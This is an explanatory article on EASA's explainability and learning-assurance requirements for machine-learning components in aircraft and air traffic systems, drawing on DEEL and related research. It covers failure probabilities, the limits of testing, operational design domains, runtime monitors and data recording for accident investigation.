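# Explainability requirements for AI in safety-critical aviation, and the DEEL project

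## How is an aircraft system certified, and what changes when part of it is learned?

In aviation, explainability is the ability of a system containing artificial intelligence (AI) to give people usable information about how it produces its results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, wants every safety-related AI system to have this ability and has been working out what an applicant (the organisation seeking approval) should have to show. DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research project begun in 2018, has worked on the technical side of the same problem. EASA cites DEEL's 2021 white paper, and DEEL researchers have developed explanation methods that applicants might use. Both efforts start from how authorities already approve aircraft systems.

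### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable rules. EASA certifies aircraft types in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies them in the United States. Ground systems follow a different process in Europe, where an air traffic service provider manages changes to its own system and the competent authority approves each change.

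The rules are broad. For example, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires equipment on a large aeroplane to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. The detail is in the means of compliance, which are the methods the authority has said it accepts, or expects to accept, for showing that a requirement is met. For flight-deck equipment, the applicant lists the relevant requirements, proposes a means of compliance for each one (such as an analysis, a simulator session or a flight test) and seeks EASA's agreement, preferably early.

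How much evidence the authority requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers consider what would happen if each function of a system stopped working or gave wrong results. A landing aid that visibly switches itself off may slightly increase the crew's workload, while one that shows a false position close to the ground, with no warning, could cause the aeroplane to crash. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the American rule for system failures, sorts such "failure conditions" into five classes and sets a tolerated probability for each. The last column below adds the development assurance level (a grade for the rigour of development) that industry practice normally assigns to each class.

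| Class | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra crew workload | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
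| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

A failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour is meant to be low enough that the failure is not expected during the whole working life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a failure condition at exactly that rate would be expected 0.09 times over the fleet's life. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its calculated probability, and it generally regards a purely numerical argument as insufficient because the inputs to the calculation are uncertain.

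Software is hard to fit into this arithmetic. Engineers can estimate how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and appears whenever particular inputs trigger it. According to EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), the usual solution is to rely on development assurance instead of quantifying the software's reliability. This means following a disciplined development process, more demanding at level A than at level D, to make the risk of a dangerous error acceptably low.

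### How conventional software earns its approval

The recognised process for airborne software is the industry standard DO-178C, whose European equivalent is ED-12C. Suppose, for example, that an aeroplane needs a warning when it is below 500 feet with its flaps set for landing and its landing gear not locked down. The software team first turns this into a high-level requirement with exact inputs, thresholds and a time limit for the warning to sound. It then writes low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as which altimeter to read, what to do if two altimeters disagree, and how long the condition must last before the alarm starts. A programmer writes the code, and reviewers check it against those requirements.

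Records link the steps in both directions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard requires this traceability so that the developer can justify every line of embedded code as the implementation of some requirement. Testers write test cases from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those cases exercise. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The landing-gear warning has three conditions, so four tests are enough: one with all three true, when the alarm should sound, and three with a different condition false each time, when it should stay silent. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

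### What a trained model is

The method depends on developers being able to write down the requirements. Vidot and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse doubt that anyone can do this for a function that finds a runway in a camera image. No text or conventional model covers every way a runway can appear in different weather and light, through sensors with their own biases. Developers instead collect images, possibly millions, and train a model on them.

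The model is often a neural network, which is a very long arithmetic expression. Its inputs are the brightness values of the image's pixels. The first layer multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds other numbers called biases, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results go into a second layer of the same kind, then a third, and so on. The final numbers can represent, for example, the positions of the runway's corners in the image.

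At the outset the weights are arbitrary and the answers useless. In supervised learning, the approach that EASA treats in most depth, every training image carries a label with the correct answer. A cost function measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and the training algorithm changes the weights slightly so as to reduce that distance. After a great many repetitions the developers freeze the weights and install the network. (The 2024 guidance excludes systems that continue to learn in service.)

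Programmers write the code that carries out the multiplications and can assure it in the old way, but training sets the weights. Two networks with identical code but different training images can behave quite differently, which is why EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and this loss of traceability underlies much of the authorities' interest in explanations.

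### Generalisation and the operational design domain

A network can give the right answer for every image in its training set and still fail on a new one. Generalisation is its ability to maintain its performance on new data. To estimate this, developers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that they use only at the end.

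Statistical theory can sometimes put a limit on the difference between measured and true performance. Let *r* be the model's error rate over all the inputs it could face and *r̂* the error rate measured on a sample. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of such a guarantee:

Pr( |*r* − *r̂*| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The true and measured error rates differ by no more than ε, except with a small probability δ. When the error is measured on the training data, ε depends on the complexity of the model, the number of examples and δ. Complexity no longer matters if a finished model is tested on fresh data, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) for *n* independent test images. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.016, so the true error rate is within 1.6 percentage points of the measured rate, at 99% confidence.

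That figure is very coarse compared with one in a billion. The two quantities are different, because a runway missed in one video frame is not yet a failure condition, and the rest of the system may catch the error. But successive video frames are far from independent, so 10,000 of them carry less information than the formula assumes.

The guarantee also requires that the images in service come from the same population as the test images, and this condition matters more in practice. A network tested on dry runways in daylight has no such guarantee for snow at dusk. Developers therefore have to state the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of conditions and inputs for which they designed the learned component and guarantee its performance. For the runway detector, the ODD might cover distance, approach angle, visibility, time of day and type of runway marking, including combinations,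 since the acceptable range of one parameter can depend on another. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the broader operational domain of the complete system, which the ODD refines. Developers use the ODD to choose training and test data, and a monitor can later check incoming data against its limits in flight.

Learning assurance is EASA's name for the extension of development assurance to this kind of work. It consists of the "planned and systematic actions" that substantiate, with adequate confidence, two things: that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component built around the model consequently meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. (Robustness here means stable behaviour under all foreseeable conditions, including disturbed inputs.)

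EASA does not yet have an anticipated means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest criticality. It will therefore initially accept supervised learning only in components that contain no software or hardware item at level A or B, the two most demanding levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will begin with level D. Applicants also may not lower the level of an item inside a learned component, although system architecture can sometimes justify this elsewhere.

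### Who decides, the person or the system

Besides criticality, EASA grades an application by how work is divided between the AI-based system and its end user, the person who works with it in operation. The 2024 concept paper's scheme has three levels, each split in two. In the table, "authority" means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The examples for Levels 1B to 3A follow EASA's; those for 1A and 3B are illustrations that fit its definitions.

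| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | A forecast of an aircraft's climb rate on a controller's display |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the end user choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and may take decisions, under the end user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off at any time |
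| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, with tasks reassigned in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it when alerted | Limited | A drone in a fleet whose operator ends its flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | A cargo drone that flies its whole route unsupervised |

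The applicant classifies the system once, by the highest capability it offers, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. This scale is separate from development assurance levels A to E, and a low level on one does not imply a low level on the other. For example, a Level 1B system only makes suggestions, but a bad suggestion at the wrong moment might have severe effects. Both scales affect which of EASA's objectives apply.

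EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists four levels, including a new Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information automatically, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. The 2024 paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. Its proposed successor, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

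### What counts as an explanation

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to provide a person with "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with appropriate detail and timing, "on how an AI/ML [machine learning] application produces its results". The definition leaves open what that information, the explanation, should consist of, because this depends on the recipient. For example, a description of a network's inner layers may help its developer but be useless to a pilot on final approach. EASA therefore separates development and post-operations explainability, which is for engineers, authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, from operational explainability, which is for pilots, controllers and other end users during their work.

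Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example how the error in a runway position grows with distance and which image features generally drive the answer. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the network placed a corner of the runway at a particular point in one frame. An engineer looking for a systematic weakness needs a global explanation, while an investigator examining a single event will usually begin with a local one. Many local explanations do not necessarily add up to a global one. If a network relied on the painted runway markings in a thousand sample frames, that is encouraging, but it does not establish what the network would use when snow covers the paint.

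The other difference is where the explanation comes from. Engineers compute a post hoc explanation after training, for a model that was not designed to be understandable. A common type is the attribution map, an image that scores each part of an input by its influence on one output. The map comes from a separate calculation, so it can look plausible but have little to do with what the network computed. Researchers call the match between an explanation and the model's actual computation faithfulness.

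When a model is understandable by construction, its calculation is the explanation, so the explanation is faithful. For example, a short decision tree might raise an alert if closing speed exceeds one threshold and distance falls below another. Anyone who knows what those quantities mean can follow it step by step. But decision trees are not always easy to understand. One with ten thousand branches is as hard to follow as a neural network, and a reader could follow every step of a tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels and still learn nothing about runways.

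## Why do certification authorities ask for explanations?

### The loss of traceability

According to Vidot and colleagues, conventional airborne software needs no separate explanation because every line of code is already accounted for by the requirements it traces to. If a landing-gear warning sounds at the wrong moment, an engineer can find the code that triggered it, trace it to the low-level and high-level requirements, and work out which of them is wrong, but this traceability is lost when software is produced by training a model.

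An authority can use the chain from requirements to code to check that the developer has implemented every requirement and that the software does nothing else, since a line of code that traces to no requirement is easy to spot. Neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can point to the weights that implement "detect the runway in light rain", so tracing can't show that the implementation is complete, and nobody can tell an unwanted weight from the others.

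The requirements are incomplete because training images replace part of the specification. EASA told the 2026 conference that behaviour may be hard to describe fully with the conventional method of passing requirements down from system to component. A reviewer may then have no written requirement to judge an odd output against. A detector that marks a taxiway as a runway is plainly wrong, but the requirements may not specify whether it is right to place the start of a half-cleared, snowy runway at the edge of the cleared strip.

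Vidot and colleagues add that training can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent. They give biased or mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process as possible causes. If the people labelling images consistently mark the painted start of a runway a few metres too early, for example, the network will learn their mistake. If the same people also labelled the test images, the test will count the mistake as correct.

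Vidot and colleagues expect no change to the regulations themselves for models that stop learning before installation. Systems must still perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions, but the industry standards do not give enough guidance on how to show this for a trained model. Vidot and colleagues think authorities could request explainability, where the safety level of the function requires it, to add confidence to the rest of the demonstration.

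### How far testing can go

An applicant might hope to fill the gap by testing the finished system for long enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what this would take for software of any kind. They treat the program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has the same small probability of failing on each one. Over many inputs, the chance of getting through without a failure falls exponentially with time. With a failure rate of *p* per hour,

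Pr(no failure in *T* hours) = e^(−*pT*)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the applicant must run a test long enough that software with a rate of exactly *p* would pass without failure only 5% of the time. For a test of length *T*, setting e^(−*pT*) = 0.05 gives *T* = ln(20)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A runway detector that processes ten images a second would have to process about 100 trillion images in that time.

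Running several copies in parallel divides the time by the number of copies. The table applies the formula to each assurance level, assuming for simplicity that the tolerated rate for a failure condition applies directly to the software and that testing is the only evidence.

| Level | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
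| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli's figures are higher because they allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour flight and calculate the expected time to the first failure. That time is 1.14 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies. Service experience would not be enough either, because 90 million failure-free hours, the lifetime total of a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

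These figures are also minimums. They assume that the failure rate is constant, that test inputs occur in the same proportions as inputs in service, that somebody notices every failure, and that the software does not change. If developers correct a failure, they have a new program and the count restarts from zero. As with the generalisation guarantee, the condition on inputs is especially hard to meet for a camera-based function.

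Developers might instead extrapolate from the way the failure rate falls as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last bug would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, estimates of that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

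There are exceptions for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A tool that plans one inspection a day might qualify, but a digital flight control system, with ten or more inputs a second, does not. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, although probably impractical in others. He warns that where it is possible, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The general picture is closer to Littlewood's finding, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

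Applicants cannot test even conventional level A software to a failure rate of one in a billion, so authorities rely on development assurance. With a learned component, the applicant loses much of the evidence that development assurance normally supplies and cannot replace it with testing.

The difficulty is also smaller at the levels that matter today. EASA will not initially accept learned items at levels A and B, so the most demanding rows of the table describe applications that nobody can yet propose under its guidance. At levels C and D, the number of hours is manageable, but it remains doubtful whether the test conditions match those in service. More hours of the same flying would not resolve that doubt.

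### The needs EASA lists

EASA identifies four groups who need explanations: people who develop an AI application, people who approve it, people who work with it, and people who analyse afterwards what it did. Two kinds of explainability are enough for these groups, because everyone except the end user wants a very detailed view of how the model works internally. EASA refers to DEEL's white paper for a fuller treatment by type of user.

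For development and post-operations use, EASA's list of motivations is, in slightly simplified wording:

- to develop the trustworthiness of the system
- to establish causal relationships between the model's input and output
- to find the boundaries of the model and help to fix it
- to reveal undesirable bias in the data or the model
- to identify and explain errors, or poor performance in some areas of the input space
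- to support certification and oversight
- to support continuous analysis of the system's behaviour
- to support the investigation of accidents and incidents

For end users, explanations should contribute to building trust, to anticipating what the system will do, and to understanding its decisions and actions.

Several of these needs overlap, and the first is more a general aim than a specific need. The more specific ones are easier to judge with examples.

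Explanations can help engineers find model errors that test scores miss. For example, a runway detector might score well on its test images while attribution maps for one airport keep highlighting a motorway beside the runway. The network may have learned to locate the runway from the motorway, and the score cannot reveal this because the test images show the same motorway. Engineers can check by masking the motorway in some images and seeing whether the detected runway corners move.

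Explanations can support approval by pointing to conditions that may be missing from the applicant's operational design domain (ODD). For example, the ODD for a runway detector might cover distance, approach angle and visibility, but explanations suggest that the detector also responds to the shadows of trees along the runway. The authority can then ask whether the tests included low winter sun, and the applicant must either add the height of the sun to the ODD or show that it makes no difference.

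Certification authorities ask for explanations partly so that investigators can work out what caused an accident. Suppose an aeroplane touches down short of the runway after its camera-based guidance jumps for three seconds. The recorded output shows when the jump happened. Because the network's weights are frozen, investigators can rerun the model on the recorded images and calculate which part of the picture most influenced the output, perhaps a reflection on wet tarmac. This requires the images to survive, so EASA wants applicants to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

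An explanation can help a pilot anticipate an AI system's behaviour. EASA's examples of a Level 1B system include an assistant that proposes an airport for a diversion. If the pilot can see that the assistant proposes one airport because of the crosswind forecast at another, the pilot also knows that a new forecast may change the proposal, and can plan for that.

### Does explanation make a system safer?

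Pilots make some of the strongest demands for explanations. *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade-press article on EASA's proposed rules, quotes the European Cockpit Association, which regards systems as "unsuitable" for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association represents pilots and also wants them to remain the sole decision-makers, so its position is evidence of what the profession wants but does not show that explanations prevent accidents.

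A sceptic could reply that an authority should care whether a system fails dangerously, and that people who understand a system well can still crash with it. Good data, thorough verification, runtime monitors and a conventional fallback all address failure directly. Suppose a detector gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors. Undetected errors then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, without anyone having to explain the network. The monitor can be ordinary software with every line traced to a requirement.

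This is a serious argument, but the multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the detector is wrong. Butler and Finelli discuss a similar assumption, that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and conclude that experiments cannot justify it at very low failure rates. A monitor that compares the detected position with satellite navigation is much more clearly independent than a second program using the same camera, because the same fog could cause errors in both programs. To choose a suitable monitor, engineers need some idea of what causes the detector's errors, and explanations can help them find out.

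EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. Without confidence in the system's performance and intended behaviour, it says, "AI explainability is impractical". Explaining how an unreliable model reached its answer would not make the answer reliable. But EASA also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough. It therefore expects explainability to support at least a stronger link between input and output, the detection of bias left in the model, and the absence of unintended behaviours.

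The last of these is close to what traceability used to provide, and it is also the hardest for an explanation to deliver. Examining 5,000 outputs may uncover an unintended behaviour, but it cannot show that there are no others. (Post hoc methods can also misdescribe the model, which makes a clean result weaker still.)

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "explainability" covers. EASA's explainability objectives also include indicating confidence in the model's output and checking that inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. Most engineers would call both runtime monitoring. Someone who sees no value in attribution maps could therefore still support much of what EASA calls explainability.

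### When the model stays opaque

EASA's framework has a separate block, called safety risk mitigation, for cases in which an applicant cannot practicably meet all the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. After planning the other work, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection. In doing so, the applicant considers how fully it has covered those objectives, any experience in service, the AI level and the criticality of the learned component. Extra protection is more likely to be necessary when the system has more authority or its function is more critical.

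EASA's main example of such protection is a monitor that checks the component's output, disables the AI-based system if necessary and hands over to a traditional backup. For a camera-based landing aid, this could mean removing the camera guidance from the display and returning to the conventional instrument approach. Where relevant, the end user may also be able to switch the function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The safety assessment has to include these measures, and it may require them to be independent of the learned component. The measures cannot make up for a gap in the safety assessment or in the work on information security or ethics.

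This block lets an applicant make up for some missing explanation with system architecture, which the sceptic can fairly call a concession. But it only works if a backup can do the job. A landing aid can often fall back on an instrument approach or a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away), but it is harder to say what would replace a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft designed for a reduced crew.

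Explanation has the clearest advantage over testing and monitoring when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that locates a runway by the motorway beside it makes no error at that airport, so tests there will pass and a monitor will have nothing to detect. The error appears later, at an airport where the road is in a different place. Explanation can also help find the cause after a monitor has intervened. A record that the camera and satellite positions differed by 40 metres does not show whether the cause was a dirty lens, an unusual runway marking or bad training labels, and each needs a different correction across the fleet.

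Explanations can also matter when there is no independent reference for checking the system's output. A monitor can compare a runway position with data from another sensor, but no sensor measures which diversion airport is best. The pilot's judgement is then an important check, and it is hard for a pilot to judge a recommendation that comes without reasons.

The objection holds when people offer explanations as proof of safety. The attribution map only suggested that the network was using the motorway, and the experiment with the masked road would confirm it. Attribution maps don't provide a failure rate, however many are collected, so they could not justify moving a component from level C to level A. Models built to be understandable may improve on this, but they also need empirical testing.

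The objection is also strong for end users when the function is simple and can be checked against an independent source. EASA accepts this at Level 1A, where its examples include an improved display of nearby traffic, and sees no need for special explanations to the crew beyond existing human-factors practice. It still expects to need development and post-operations explainability at every AI level, with the amount depending on criticality.

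## What must be explained to engineers, authorities and investigators?

EASA's 2024 concept paper has nine objectives for development and post-operations explainability, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. The 2021 paper had a separate chapter on explainability. EASA has since moved the guidance on explainability for pilots and controllers to the human-factors chapter and put these nine objectives under AI assurance, directly after learning assurance, as part of the engineering evidence about the model.

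Seven objectives come with an anticipated means of compliance, which indicates the evidence EASA expects to accept. Five of these concern data recording. For most of the other objectives, applicants have to propose their own evidence. A simplified version of one EASA use case, a model that predicts aircraft climb and descent rates for air traffic control, can show what that evidence might be.

### Stakeholders and their needs

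Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end user who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life. The list gives each stakeholder's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including assumed training and skills. EASA expects the list to cover at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

The evidence could be a simple table. For the climb-rate model, one row might describe an engineer at the air traffic service provider who reviews the predictions every month and knows statistics but has never trained a neural network. Another might describe an accident investigator who has never seen the model. The applicant could test these assumptions by giving a sample explanation to someone with the stated background and asking them questions about it.

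*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes EASA's scheme as having three parts, with post-operations explainability separate from development. EASA combines the two, but separating them makes practical sense because a developer can retrain the model and repeat an experiment, while an investigator has only the data that survived.

EXP-02 requires the applicant to characterise the explainability needs of each stakeholder or group. EASA limits this to needs that support development and learning assurance, which suits engineers better than investigators. Investigators' needs mostly come up under EXP-09. Under the anticipated means of compliance, explainability should support at least three goals.

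**A stronger link from input to output** partly replaces the lost trace from requirements to code. Engineers want to know which inputs drive a prediction, and in which direction. For example, a heavier aircraft climbs more slowly, all else being equal, so engineers can raise the mass by 5% in a sample of flights and check whether the predicted climb rate falls. If it rises, the model may be using mass as a stand-in for something else, such as aircraft type. Changing one input at a time can create combinations that never occur in service, and odd results for those matter less. *Explainable AI* (2026) recommends a similar approach to certification in general, with engineers judging explanations against physical laws and known relationships in the field.

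**Detection of residual bias.** The bias is "residual" because the applicant should already have looked for bias in the training data. Suppose the climb-rate model is wrong by 100 feet per minute on average for 95% of flights, and by 500 for the remaining 5%, which all involve one type of turboprop. The overall average is 120, which looks fine. Engineers can find this problem without any explanation method by sorting the errors by aircraft type. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the right category to sort by.

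EASA wants this search to cover the trained model, the inference model or both. The inference model is the version converted to run on the operational computer, often with less precise numbers. Explanations computed for the trained model may not hold exactly for the inference model, so an applicant who examines only the trained model should also show that the conversion changed little.

**Absence of unintended behaviours.** A sample of explanations can only put a limit on how common unintended behaviours are. If engineers examine 5,000 randomly chosen predictions and find nothing strange, they can use the calculation for failure-free hours to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6 predictions in 10,000 are strange. A system making ten predictions a second could still produce a strange one every three minutes, and the claim assumes that the engineers would recognise a strange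 prediction. But EASA only says that explainability should support the goal. A realistic submission would probably name specific unintended behaviours, such as reliance on the airline's call sign, and show how the applicant tested for each.

### Methods for the model and for its outputs

Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that meet these needs. These methods can explain the model as a whole, single outputs, or both. EASA takes its examples from a 2021 report it wrote with Daedalean, its partner on a use case for visual landing guidance. The examples are for convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges.

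| Method | What it explains | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | The model | The pattern that a filter responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle |
| Maximally activating inputs | The model | The images that produce the strongest response in one part of the network |
| Generative methods | The model | Artificial images built to show what the network has learned |
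| Activation visualisation | One output | The parts of the network that respond to a given image |
| Local approximation | One output | A simple model that imitates the network for inputs close to the given one |
| Saliency map | One output | An attribution map of the pixels that most influenced the result |

EASA calls this material "illustrative at this point in time" because it applies particularly to image networks. No explanation method is therefore an accepted means of compliance yet, so an applicant cannot assume that saliency maps will be enough. EASA expects research to produce better-established techniques and may then add objectives or means of compliance.

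The list is also of limited use outside computer vision. The climb-rate model takes numbers such as mass, temperature and altitude as input, so it has no image filters to inspect. Local approximation and scoring each input by its influence would still work, but the applicant would have to justify both.

The documentation should at least match each need from EXP-02 to a method and record the settings used, but that would not show that the method works. A trial on a copy of the model with a known fault would be more convincing, for example a copy trained on data in which one airline's flights always climb slowly. If the method does not reveal that the copy relies on the airline, engineers have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with the real model.

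### Confidence and operating limits

EXP-04 requires the system to be able to indicate its confidence in the learned component's output. EASA wants this indication to rest on actual measurements or quantified uncertainty, so a score that only looks like a percentage is not enough. Calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches observed accuracy, is the obvious evidence. If the climb-rate model gives ranges with 95% confidence, about 50 of every 1,000 aircraft should climb at a rate outside their range. If 150 do, the model is overconfident.

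Calibration alone is a weak test. A model that reports 95% confidence in every prediction and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The applicant should therefore also show that confidence is lower where errors are more common.

The next three objectives cover monitoring. EXP-05 is about whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), EXP-06 about whether outputs stay within specified performance limits, and EXP-07 about whether confidence stays at a specified level. The monitors catch different problems:

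| Situation | Input monitor (EXP-05) | Output monitor (EXP-06) | Confidence monitor (EXP-07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air is colder than the ODD allows | Alert | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps nothing |
| The model predicts an impossible climb rate | Perhaps nothing | Alert | Perhaps nothing |
| Similar flights in the past climbed at very different rates | Nothing | Nothing | Alert |
| The prediction is plausible and confident but wrong | Nothing | Nothing at the time | Nothing |

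EASA wants the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. The system can detect an out-of-range value from a single input, such as a temperature below the permitted minimum, but it needs many inputs to detect a change in distribution. For example, if a new, heavier aircraft type grows from 2% to 30% of the traffic, each flight may still be within limits even though almost a third of the model's predictions now concern a type that was rare in its training data.

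The quality of the ODD limits how good the input monitor can be. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center point out that developers have no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and they propose a tabular language for it. Without such guidance, two applicants with the same model might set different limits, and their monitors would raise alerts in different conditions.

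The output monitor has to check each output before anyone knows the right answer. For climb rates, radar shows within minutes how fast the aircraft actually climbed, so the system can keep a running count of its errors. When a model recommends a diversion airport, the right answer never becomes known, because nobody learns how diverting to the other airports would have turned out. Its monitor has to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the recommended runway is long enough.

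As evidence for all three monitors, an applicant could test each one on data that should trigger an alert and data that should not, and report its rates of missed and false alerts. EASA gives no acceptable value for either rate. The only anticipated means of compliance here is for EXP-07, which repeats that the system should compute a level of confidence and adds that the explanations should include it as needed.

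### Recording

EXP-08 lists the output of these monitors among the data to record. An applicant can show that this output is recorded by triggering an alert in a test and then finding it in the recording.

EXP-09 is much broader and requires the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with its end user. EASA distinguishes three uses of this data.

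| Use | Who does it | Example | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use in operation | The organisation using the system, within its safety management | An airline's flight data monitoring programme shows how crews use the system | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Inputs in service drift away from the original ODD assumptions | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | The official safety investigators | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | Needed if the system is airborne |

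One recording solution can serve more than one use. EASA says it is often preferable for the AI-based system to send the data to a dedicated recorder rather than record it itself. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates.

The data must let the operator and the applicant detect deviations from expected behaviour. They should be able to tell what each deviation was, when it happened and how large it was, follow trends over longer periods, and reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Because a deviation can't be detected before it starts, the system would have to record continuously or keep the last few minutes of data in a temporary store. EASA also wants authorised users to have timely and complete access to the data, and tools to convert it into a form they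 can understand.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies these requirements to the logs of a simulated copy of British en-route airspace in which AI agents control traffic. The logs should cover the whole simulation, contain everything needed to identify deviations and be easy to retrieve. This is easier to arrange in a simulation, where the computer already holds every input, than on board an aircraft.

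After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct three things:

- the exact order of the system's inputs and outputs
- any point at which communication or cooperation between the system and its end user got worse
- any unexpected behaviour of the system that helps to explain the accident

Suppose two aircraft come too close after a controller relied on a predicted climb rate. Investigators would want the prediction, the data behind it, any alert and the time at which each appeared on the screen. They would also want to know whether the controller noticed the alert. EASA accepts that this may require recordings of voice communications or images of the controller's workstation. To rerun the model, investigators would need the exact version in use that day as well. (EASA has only official safety investigations in mind here, whose aim is to prevent further accidents and not to assign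 responsibility.)

Airborne systems must also meet physical requirements. The memory must survive a crash and hold its data for a long time without power, and investigators need ways to find it and to read it if it is damaged. The amount of data may be a problem for a camera-based system. Ten uncompressed greyscale images a second, at four megapixels each and one byte per pixel, come to 40 megabytes a second, or 144 gigabytes an hour. Compression reduces this but can alter pixels, so the applicant should check that investigators who rerun the model on the compressed images would get the same answer.

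The best evidence for EXP-09 would probably be a rehearsal in which someone outside the development team tries to work out what happened in a staged incident, using the recording and the tools and documentation that investigators would have.

### Is this explanation?

An explanation ordinarily tells somebody why something happened, and by that standard only the first three objectives are clearly about explanation. A confidence score indicates how far to trust a prediction, a monitor shows whether the system is within its limits, and a recorder preserves facts. An applicant could do all of this well and still not know why the model predicted a particular climb rate.

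*Explainable AI* compares explainability to inspecting a structure, because it clarifies why a model behaves as it does and "not merely how well". Calibration measures how well a model does, so it is not explainability in this sense. Calibration also does not fit well with EASA's own definition, which refers to information on how an application produces its results.

EASA's broader usage has some merit. An alert that the air is colder than anything in the ODD gives an engineer a possible reason for a bad prediction. Nobody can explain an accident without recorded data, even though the data is not itself an explanation, and EASA's wording of EXP-09 reflects this. The British airspace framework similarly discusses both its logs and its displays of AI agents' plans under the claim that the agents can explain those plans.

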